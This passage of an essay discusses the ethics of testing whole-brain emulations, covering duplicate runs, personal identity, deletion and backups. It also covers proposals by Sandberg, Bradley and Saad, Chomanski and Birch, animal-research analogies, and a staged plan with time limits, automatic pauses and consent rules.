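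He also argues that tiny differences should not matter much. If one copy of Alice briefly sees a slightly different shade of red, her life has almost the same value as before. So if identical copies add nothing, nearly identical copies add very little. This could apply to the ordinary version of the sweep. Its 10,000 dark, silent minutes might feel nearly the same even if the neurons fired at different times, so the whole sweep might count for little more than one minute.

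The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. Ten thousand slightly different minutes of panic are surely much worse than one. If tiny differences do not matter much, 10,000 identical minutes must also be much worse than one. This seems the better way to use the argument, because it is more obvious that similar panics add harm than that exact repeats do not.

Uncertainty about whether duplicate runs count once or separately makes little difference in practice. If a laboratory gives a 20 per cent chance to their counting once, it should expect about 480,000 seconds of experience from them (0.8 × 600,000 + 0.2 × 60).

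Developers can avoid many exact repeats by recording a run in full. A comment in *Consciousness of simulations and uploads* contrasts rerunning a brain from the same state with building a second brain whose neurons ignore their inputs and follow a log of the first. The rerun should produce the same experience again, but Bostrom's account suggests that the second brain would not, because its neurons do not respond to one another. Only searching the log for a fault is safer still, because no model is running.

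### One subject or ten thousand?

Every run in the ordinary sweep begins with the same memories. If the model is a human emulation, each run could begin with someone who believes they are the person in the scanner. Whether they are all the same subject is a separate question.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work Kent discusses, thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the links between a person's earlier and later thoughts and memories. He imagined someone dividing into two people. He concluded that the original person would be neither of them, but should regard the division as about as good as ordinary survival. On this view, the sweep is one life dividing into 10,000 short branches. Each branch is continuous with the person before the scan, but not with the other branches.

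The total distress is the same however many subjects there are, but the number of subjects affects who bears it. Ten thousand subjects might each have one minute of distress, or one subject might have all ten thousand minutes, nearly a week, without ever knowing about more than one of them.

Whether the discarded runs had their own subjects also affects whether the laboratory could make amends by giving the finished emulation a long and happy life. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that benefits to one life cannot compensate for wrongs to another, just as a thief cannot repair a theft by giving a present to a stranger. If the discarded runs had their own subjects, the finished emulation's happiness would not compensate them. Even within one life, Bradley and Saad doubt that benefits erase wrongs. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who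 points out that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not justify punching her in the nose.

### Does ending a run wrong the subject?

Bradley and Saad base their argument on an imaginary emulation called Emma. A company builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and adjusts her by trial and error. At first her processing is too disordered for her to have beliefs or desires. Later it resembles dreaming or psychosis, and she begins to think coherently only after millions of years of model time. The company then tests her behaviour, erases her memory, changes her settings and tests her again.

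They identify ten ways in which the company might wrong Emma. Several, such as deception, exploitation and denying her a vote, mainly apply to a mind that already works well. But wrongful creation, wrongful destruction and the wrongful infliction of suffering could all happen in early tests. The company creates Emma for its own purposes, knowing that it will harm her, and deletes many copies. It can't plead self-defence, because the early versions threaten nobody. Its best excuse for deleting them would be that their lives were worse than not existing, but then it would be admitting that it had made them suffer.

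How bad a deletion is depends partly on what the subject loses. On a common account, death is bad because it deprives someone of the good life they would otherwise have had. Bradley and Saad note that an emulation could lose more than a human does, since it might have lived indefinitely. A developer who could have given a bodiless emulation a body has only a weak case for claiming that it had nothing good ahead of it.

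A better reply is that the checkpoint survives. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that destroying something is worse when it is harder to replace. If other copies of an emulation exist, someone can restore it from a backup, so deleting one copy is at worst like damaging property. That may understate the harm of deleting a copy that has lived apart from the others for years. But a run in the sweep diverges from the checkpoint for only one minute, so ending it seems more like making someone forget a minute than like killing them. Separate runs are better in this respect than one continuous week, because deleting the model after that week would destroy a week of memories, though separate runs would be much worse if start-up caused panic.

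Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the full state of advanced AI systems when an instance ends, and suggest that about 0.1 per cent of the budget might be reasonable to spend on this. If that is too expensive, they recommend keeping enough information to reconstruct the state exactly. For the sweep, this would mean keeping the checkpoint, the settings and the random numbers, which would take up very little space. But reconstructing the end of a run would mean running the minute again, which, if Duplication is true, would repeat any distress it contained.

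Bradley and Saad object that backups reduce wrongful destruction only by increasing wrongful creation. It is also unclear when a company should make backups, or what would stop someone from eventually destroying them. A subject whose stored state is never resumed is no better off than one whose state the laboratory deleted. If 10,000 minds differ by only one minute of experience, preserving the checkpoint they share seems more sensible than promising each of them a separate future.

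Researchers still need to justify the runs even if they are unsure whether the emulation is conscious. Bradley and Saad argue that it would be unreasonable to put the chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's below 1 per cent, and that even 1 per cent is far more risk than we would accept from an airline. In the sweep, a 1 per cent chance of consciousness would mean an expected 100 minutes of experience.

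Emma's case is much more extreme than the sweep, and Bradley and Saad do not present it as a prediction. Their argument about destruction is much weaker when a run lasts one minute and the checkpoint survives. Their argument about suffering is less affected, because a backup cannot undo a minute of panic, which is bad for the subject whether or not it has plans for the future.

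## Rules for acceptable development runs

No published rules appear to deal specifically with development runs of brain emulations. But philosophers have proposed rules for conscious software in general, and scientists who experiment on animals work under limits on suffering. These suggest a workable policy for mammalian models, under which developers would keep the model in an anaesthesia-like state unless a test needs it awake, attach a body and check it before waking the model, and keep the awake time short.

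### Sandberg's cautious default

In his 2014 paper, Sandberg proposes that developers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the brain it copies, and treat it accordingly. Live Science quotes him as saying that if it is cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, it is just as cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail.

The closest biological equivalent of a bodiless run would be to cut every nerve that enters a mouse's brain and keep the mouse awake. Few animal-research committees would approve that just to check firing rates, so the rule is very strict for runs that developers would otherwise consider routine. It is less helpful for an emulated patch of cortex, because the original is only a piece of tissue.

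Sandberg also proposes virtual painkillers: developers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. He thinks this might work far better than real drugs. As Ars Technica notes, this assumes that pain is an animal's only source of suffering. A model without a body receives no bodily pain signals, so leaving them out would not help it. The proposal becomes useful when developers attach a body, because a wrongly scaled pain signal could then do great harm.

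Sandberg does consider monotony. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, reporting on one of his talks, mentions that worlds like Second Life might be too boring, and developers would then have to enrich them.

Sandberg's principle also covers emulations that go wrong. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his argument that if we may not pull the plug on a human patient, we may not do so to an emulation in the same condition. A laboratory could therefore end up with many emulated "patients" that need a lot of resources, have no realistic hope of a cure, and from which developers learn nothing. Some might have lives not worth living, or be unable to express their wishes. Sandberg leaves open whether developers may store such an emulation while they try to make a better one.

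Storing a failed emulation seems the best option, since on most theories it experiences nothing while paused, and somebody may later learn to repair it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a spiking-neuron model of a human brain takes up 8,000 terabytes. Half of that describes the wiring, which different versions of one brain could largely share. A laboratory might forget the emulations it has stored, so it would need to make a named person responsible for reviewing them.

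### Who would enforce the rules?

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that the ethics of making emulations depends mainly on institutions. He starts by defining a person as extremely vulnerable if they can get something they need to flourish only from someone else, who is free to withhold it. An emulation that needs sensory input fits this definition, and its developers might withhold the input without realising that anyone needed it.

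Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. In return, a man called Balthasar will control a device that can change the child's personality or kill it. Accepting would be fine if everyone could be trusted to act justly, and clearly wrong if everyone were cruel. Real people are in between, so whether it is right to accept depends on the rules and incentives Balthasar faces.

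Chomanski doubts that any of the obvious safeguards (licensing developers, monitoring them and punishing abuses) would work well. Interest groups could capture the licensing body, and there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. The US Animal Welfare Act does not cover the rats and mice that laboratories use most.

Chomanski suggests that emulations could instead pay competing protection agencies out of their earnings, and switch agencies if they were unhappy. This could not help an emulation that runs for one minute and earns nothing. But he also mentions that if emulation preserved personal identity, people could sign a contract with an agency before being emulated, which would suit test runs much better. For animal emulations, he would let outsiders sue the developers and keep part of the damages. Outsiders would need evidence, so developers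 would have to keep records of every run, including discarded ones.

In 2021 Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. In an earlier comparison quoted by Gizmodo, he likened the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had deliberately created with mental disabilities in order to study them. He argued that these machines would experience their own defects and have no representatives on any ethics committee. The ban would allow today's silent fly models, but it would probably forbid an active model of a whole mouse brain, even in an unverified anaesthesia-like state. Chomanski objects that outlawing emulation would sacrifice its benefits and might encourage a black market.

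In his 2024 book on the limits of sentience, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that we should take precautions in proportion to the risk once there is a realistic possibility that a being can feel. He would have panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, judge which precautions are proportionate. A panel could reasonably require a developer to attach an inexpensive simulated body, but not to abandon the project. This takes the decision away from the people who most want the run to go ahead. Since a panel could hardly meet before each of a thousand runs, it would have to approve a protocol for them instead.

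Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas published five principles for research on AI consciousness in 2025. Under these principles, an organisation should develop conscious systems only if doing so would contribute significantly to understanding AI consciousness or preventing the mistreatment of conscious AI, and only with effective controls on suffering. It should also proceed in phases, with strict safety protocols and advice from outside experts. The phased approach suits emulation because developers already need to test small parts before large ones. A company that mainly wanted to sell uploads would struggle to meet the requirement about purpose.

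Bradley and Saad, who invented the case of Emma, propose a stricter rule called Access, Monitor, Prevent. It would let developers create an advanced digital mind only if it were physically possible to turn a normally functioning human into that mind in small steps without changing how the system functions. If experience changed greatly at one of these steps, switching back and forth across that step would change the subject's experience without the subject noticing, which seems implausible. The digital mind's experiences, if it has any, are therefore probably similar to the human's. Developers would then watch for the functional signs of suffering known from humans and keep the system out of states that show them.

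Many development runs would fail this test. A bodiless emulation corresponds to a person whose brain is cut off from all its nerves, and such a person is not functioning normally. A mouse emulation corresponds to no human at all. The proposal also conflicts with one version of Sandberg's painkillers, because an emulation with its pain centre removed would no longer match a human. Shielding the emulation from painful input would not cause this problem. The proposal is therefore too strict to be much use as a rule for development, but monitoring for signs of suffering would help in any run.

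Linssen and Koene suggest that a minimum standard of fidelity could become something like a human right for emulations. Developers need to run a model to find out how faithful it is, so they could not apply such a standard to every run, but they could require a model to meet it before they wake the emulation.

### What animal and organoid research offers

Under European Union law, researchers must grade an animal procedure in advance as non-recovery, mild, moderate or severe. In a non-recovery procedure, the animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and dies without waking. The law applies to any procedure that may cause at least as much pain or distress as a properly given injection. Restraining an animal for less than a day in a special cage counts as mild, while isolating a dog or monkey completely for a long time counts as severe.

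By analogy, an anaesthetised run whose final state developers discard would be a non-recovery procedure. An awake bodiless run should count as severe until evidence shows otherwise, because it combines complete isolation with something like paralysis. Being short would not alone exempt a run, since a few seconds of panic could easily be worse than an injection.

Researchers also set humane endpoints, which are signs that an experiment should stop before the animal suffers further. A common one is the loss of 20 per cent of body weight. Developers could use humane endpoints more effectively than animal researchers can, because software could check an emulation's activity many times a second and pause it immediately, whereas stopping an animal experiment often means killing the animal.

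These laws would not automatically apply to emulations. In the United Kingdom, according to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence. Software is not living in the ordinary sense, and experiments on flies don't need a licence even when the flies are real. Regulators could extend the rules to emulated vertebrates, but they would have to decide how much of a brain must be emulated to count as an animal.

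Organoid researchers have a similar problem. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research concluded that brain organoids did not need specialised ethics review because there was no evidence that they were conscious or felt pain, but it asked researchers to watch for problems as organoids became more complex. Waiting for signs of consciousness is riskier with software, because a developer can join ten separately tested regions into a whole brain in an afternoon, whereas an organoid matures over months, which gives a committee time to meet.

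A rule based on structure would be easier to apply. Birch has proposed taking precautions with an organoid once it has a working brainstem or something else that regulates arousal in the same way. For emulations, a sensible trigger for precautions would be a brainstem connected to a cortex, or cortex that developers keep in a waking state with background drive, since that drive can replace the arousal signals that an isolated patch of cortex has lost.

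### Minimum input

The most obvious objection to supplying a body and a world is that it would waste computing power. For a human emulation, this is a weak objection. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a convincing environment for all the senses would need several hundred teraflops, or several hundred trillion operations a second. They put a human brain model made of spiking neurons at 10^18 operations a second. Taking 500 teraflops as the cost of the environment,

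(5 × 10^14) / 10^18 = 0.0005 = 0.05 per cent

The estimate for the brain may be too low. If each of the model's 10^15 connections required ten operations, a thousand times a second, the total would be 10^19 operations per second, and the share would be ten times smaller. A more detailed brain model would reduce the share further.

The objection is stronger for small animals. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse has about 0.1 per cent as many synapses as a human, so a spiking mouse model would need roughly 10^15 operations a second. An environment convincing enough for a human would add about half that amount. A mouse doesn't need human eyesight, though, and a short test needs only an adequate environment, which an ordinary game engine might supply. For a fly, the simulated body could easily need more computation than the brain.

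Developers would also have to decide which signals to add first. The order below is a proposal based on the human evidence. The computing figures come from Sandberg and Bostrom.

| Order | Input | Why it comes at this point | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blood chemistry, temperature, heartbeat | a wrong value could make the subject feel short of air | very little, since simple models suffice |
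| 2 | Position of the limbs, balance | lets the subject feel that its commands work | balance very little; the body model supplies the rest |
| 3 | Touch | tells the subject that something is supporting it | up to thousands of updates a second |
| 4 | Sound | lets someone explain what is happening | up to 16 teraflops for a room 2 metres across |
| 5 | Patterned sight | supplies most information, but only if it moves with the eyes | about 520 to 1,040 teraflops, perhaps an overestimate |

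Vision comes last here, although many developers would probably start with a camera. People tolerate blindness far better than sudden paralysis, and the exercises that protected the Manitoba volunteers didn't give them anything interesting to see. Ian Waterman's reliance on vision suggests that one very good sensory channel might justify a different order, but a short test run would not give an emulation time to adapt as he did.

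Recorded signals could replace only some of these inputs. A heartbeat does not depend on voluntary movement, so a recorded one would feel much like a simulated one. A recorded voice would also work reasonably well for a subject lying still. Recorded vision and limb positions would fail almost immediately because they would not change when the subject moved. Recordings are therefore suitable for anaesthetised runs, but an awake subject should control at least its own eyes and hands.

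Another objection, which is right for most channels, is that bad input may be worse than none. Mice fear the smell of some predators even if they have never met one. If a developer connected the wrong smell receptors, an emulated mouse in a virtual nest might smell a fox everywhere. Developers should leave such a channel off until they have checked it.

Researchers could check an emulation's sensory connections during an anaesthetised run, because early sensory areas often keep responding under anaesthesia. Before scanning a person's brain, they would press the person's left thumb under anaesthesia and record which parts of the cortex responded and how strongly. They would then press the emulation's simulated thumb and compare the responses. If the emulation's response appeared in the area for the foot, or was three times too strong, they would correct the connection before waking the emulation.

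Blood chemistry needs a different check, because developers cannot switch it off and anaesthesia might hide a wrong value. They could test the brainstem's breathing circuit on its own, varying the simulated carbon dioxide to find the level at which the circuit fires as it does in a resting animal. Most of the effort of providing good input would go into anatomy and calibration of this kind, far more than into rendering a virtual room.

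### Time limits

Evidence from humans does not establish a safe duration for running an awake model with no body, so the default time limit should be zero. A developer who wanted an exception would have to show that they could not answer the question with an anaesthetised or embodied run.

An initial limit of 15 minutes per run is defensible for an awake emulation with a working body and an adequate environment. Psychologists have left volunteers in dark, silent rooms for that long, and although some had odd experiences, the state was not generally terrible. The comparison is imperfect because the volunteers' bodies felt normal, so the very first runs should be much shorter.

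Developers should also limit the total model time that all copies spend awake, and separately limit how many times they wake the emulation, because waking may be the worst moment. Later runs should start from a checkpoint saved after the emulation had calmed down and heard an explanation.

These numbers limit the damage if developers have misjudged something. Harm may still occur below them, and a laboratory should tighten them if it finds signs of distress.

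### When anaesthesia should be the default

If an active model meets the structural trigger, developers should keep it in an anaesthesia-like state from the first update unless the test requires wakefulness. Bradley and Saad point out that taking consciousness away from a system that has it might be bad for the system in much the way that death is, whereas a system that has never been conscious loses nothing.

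These rules would burden harmless research with paperwork if they applied to every simulation labeled a brain model, so they allow exemptions. A developer can exempt a model by showing that its activity dies out when its input stops, or that it is a small circuit far below the trigger. Either check takes seconds of model time. The rules would occasionally stop a harmless mammalian model, but the delay would be short because the developer can inspect the log and continue.

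No one has verified an anaesthesia-like state in an emulation, so developers should still record anaesthetised time and avoid pointless repetition. But anaesthetised time should not have the same limit as awake time, because developers would then have no reason to prefer it.

### A staged plan

The following plan is a new proposal, not an existing standard. Its phases follow Butlin and Lappas, and its tests come largely from Linssen and Koene. Its stopping rules combine humane endpoints with the Yale team's promise to intervene if organised activity returned. The time limits and the order of the stages are matters of judgement.

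| Stage | What runs | State and input | Limit on model time | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wiring, resting voltages and software checks | no firing | none | no known errors |
| 2 | isolated circuits, including the breathing circuit | the weakest background drive that the test allows | 10 seconds a run | circuits match recordings from living tissue |
| 3 | whole brain without a body | anaesthesia-like from the first update | 1 minute a run | activity matches the original brain under anaesthesia |
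| 4 | whole brain with a body | still anaesthesia-like, one input at a time | 1 minute a run | signals reach the right places at the right strength, and muscles obey the motor neurons |
| 5 | whole brain with a body, awake | closed loop, adequate environment, no pain signals | one run of 10 seconds, then up to ten of 1 minute | outside reviewers approve anything longer |

Stage 5 allows eleven awakenings and 610 seconds of awake time, about a thousandth of what the sweep of 10,000 one-minute runs would have involved. Even so, eleven awakenings may be more than a developer needs, and a laboratory that gets its answer from the first three should stop there.

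In stages 2 to 4, software should pause the run if the model begins to behave as though it were awake. For a whole brain, a good indicator of this would be a response to a test pulse that is clearly more complex than the original brain's response under anaesthesia. For an isolated circuit, the indicator might be steady waking activity in a test meant to produce slow waves.

In stage 5, the software should pause the run if any of the following happens:

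- activity in the simulated fear or arousal circuits exceeds the highest level recorded from the original during ordinary waking life
- motor commands keep getting stronger while the body fails to move
- seizure-like activity starts anywhere, even in one small region
- the connection between brain and body fails or falls behind
- the subject gives an agreed signal to stop

The software must pause the run without waiting for a person, because at a thousand times real time, a simulated minute passes in 0.06 seconds. After a pause, developers should use the log to find out what went wrong, and not rerun the event. They should also not use the distressed state as a checkpoint.

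Some alarms will be false, since a healthy person can also be startled. The thresholds should still be low, because a false alarm takes a few hours of an engineer's time, while missing real distress could mean a minute of terror for the emulation. Some states will show none of these signs. Despair, for example, might involve very little activity in the fear circuits.

### A fly, a mouse and a person

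For a fly model like the one from 2024, the plan requires only stages 1 and 2 and a check that the model falls silent when its stimulus ends. Once it passes, developers can run it as often as they like without anaesthesia. They should add a body only if it helps the science. A future fly model with natural spontaneous activity would need a little more care. Under Sandberg's rule, developers would treat it like a real fly, and even strict laboratories place few restrictions on experiments with flies. Logging the runs and avoiding very large idle sweeps would be proportionate.

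An active whole-brain mouse model would go through all five stages. Before scanning the mouse, researchers would record its brain activity while it was awake, while it was anaesthetised, and while its whiskers and paws were being touched. For the first awake run, the developers would place the emulated mouse in a dim virtual nest. Whisker touch would be more useful to it than detailed vision, and they would leave out smell unless they had checked it. If the simulated body froze or the arousal circuits became unusually active during the first ten seconds, the developers would stop the run and return the model to stage 4.

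An emulated mouse, like a laboratory mouse, cannot consent to research. Anyone who accepts animal research for good medical reasons should be able to accept running an emulated mouse awake for a few minutes on similar terms, and may even prefer it if the emulation later replaces many real animals. Sandberg notes that developers will probably need animal experiments to make the emulations accurate, so this replacement will not be immediate.

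A human emulation should not reach stage 5 until mouse emulations, and preferably those of larger mammals, have gone through it without signs of distress. Before the scan, the person would agree to each stage, choose what should happen to flawed versions, and practise the procedure on several days, in case the scan fails to capture the most recent memories. The emulation would wake in a simulated bed like the one used in practice. It would hear a recording of the person's own voice saying that this is the test and will last ten seconds. It could move its eyes and hands, and closing its right hand would stop the run. Software would also monitor the motor neurons for that command, in case the simulated hand failed.

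The strongest moral objection is that no conscious test run is acceptable without the emulation's consent. Chomanski points out that nobody can ask an emulation for permission before it exists, and that creating it makes it extremely vulnerable. The rights proposed for human-like emulations in the 2010 Gizmodo article include the right not to be experimented on and the right not to be shut down against their will. If both rights were absolute, a developer could neither begin nor end a test without the emulation's agreement.

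For a run of ten seconds, the original person's consent is a reasonable substitute for the emulation's own. The emulation would remember giving it and would have much the same values as the original. For longer runs it is a poor substitute, because the emulation may learn what its state is like, which the original could not have known. The emulation should have the right to withdraw at any time, as volunteers in ordinary research do.

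That right would mean little if the laboratory could restart from the checkpoint until a copy agreed to continue. One copy's refusal is good evidence that the others would refuse under the same conditions, so a refusal should end all awake runs from that checkpoint until the developers have found and changed whatever caused it. Consent also does not justify every test. Sandberg notes that, under current views on self-experimentation, an emulation could not volunteer for agony on the grounds that its copy will be deleted.

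Someone who rejects the original's consent altogether would have to stop human development at stage 4, before any test of memory or planning.
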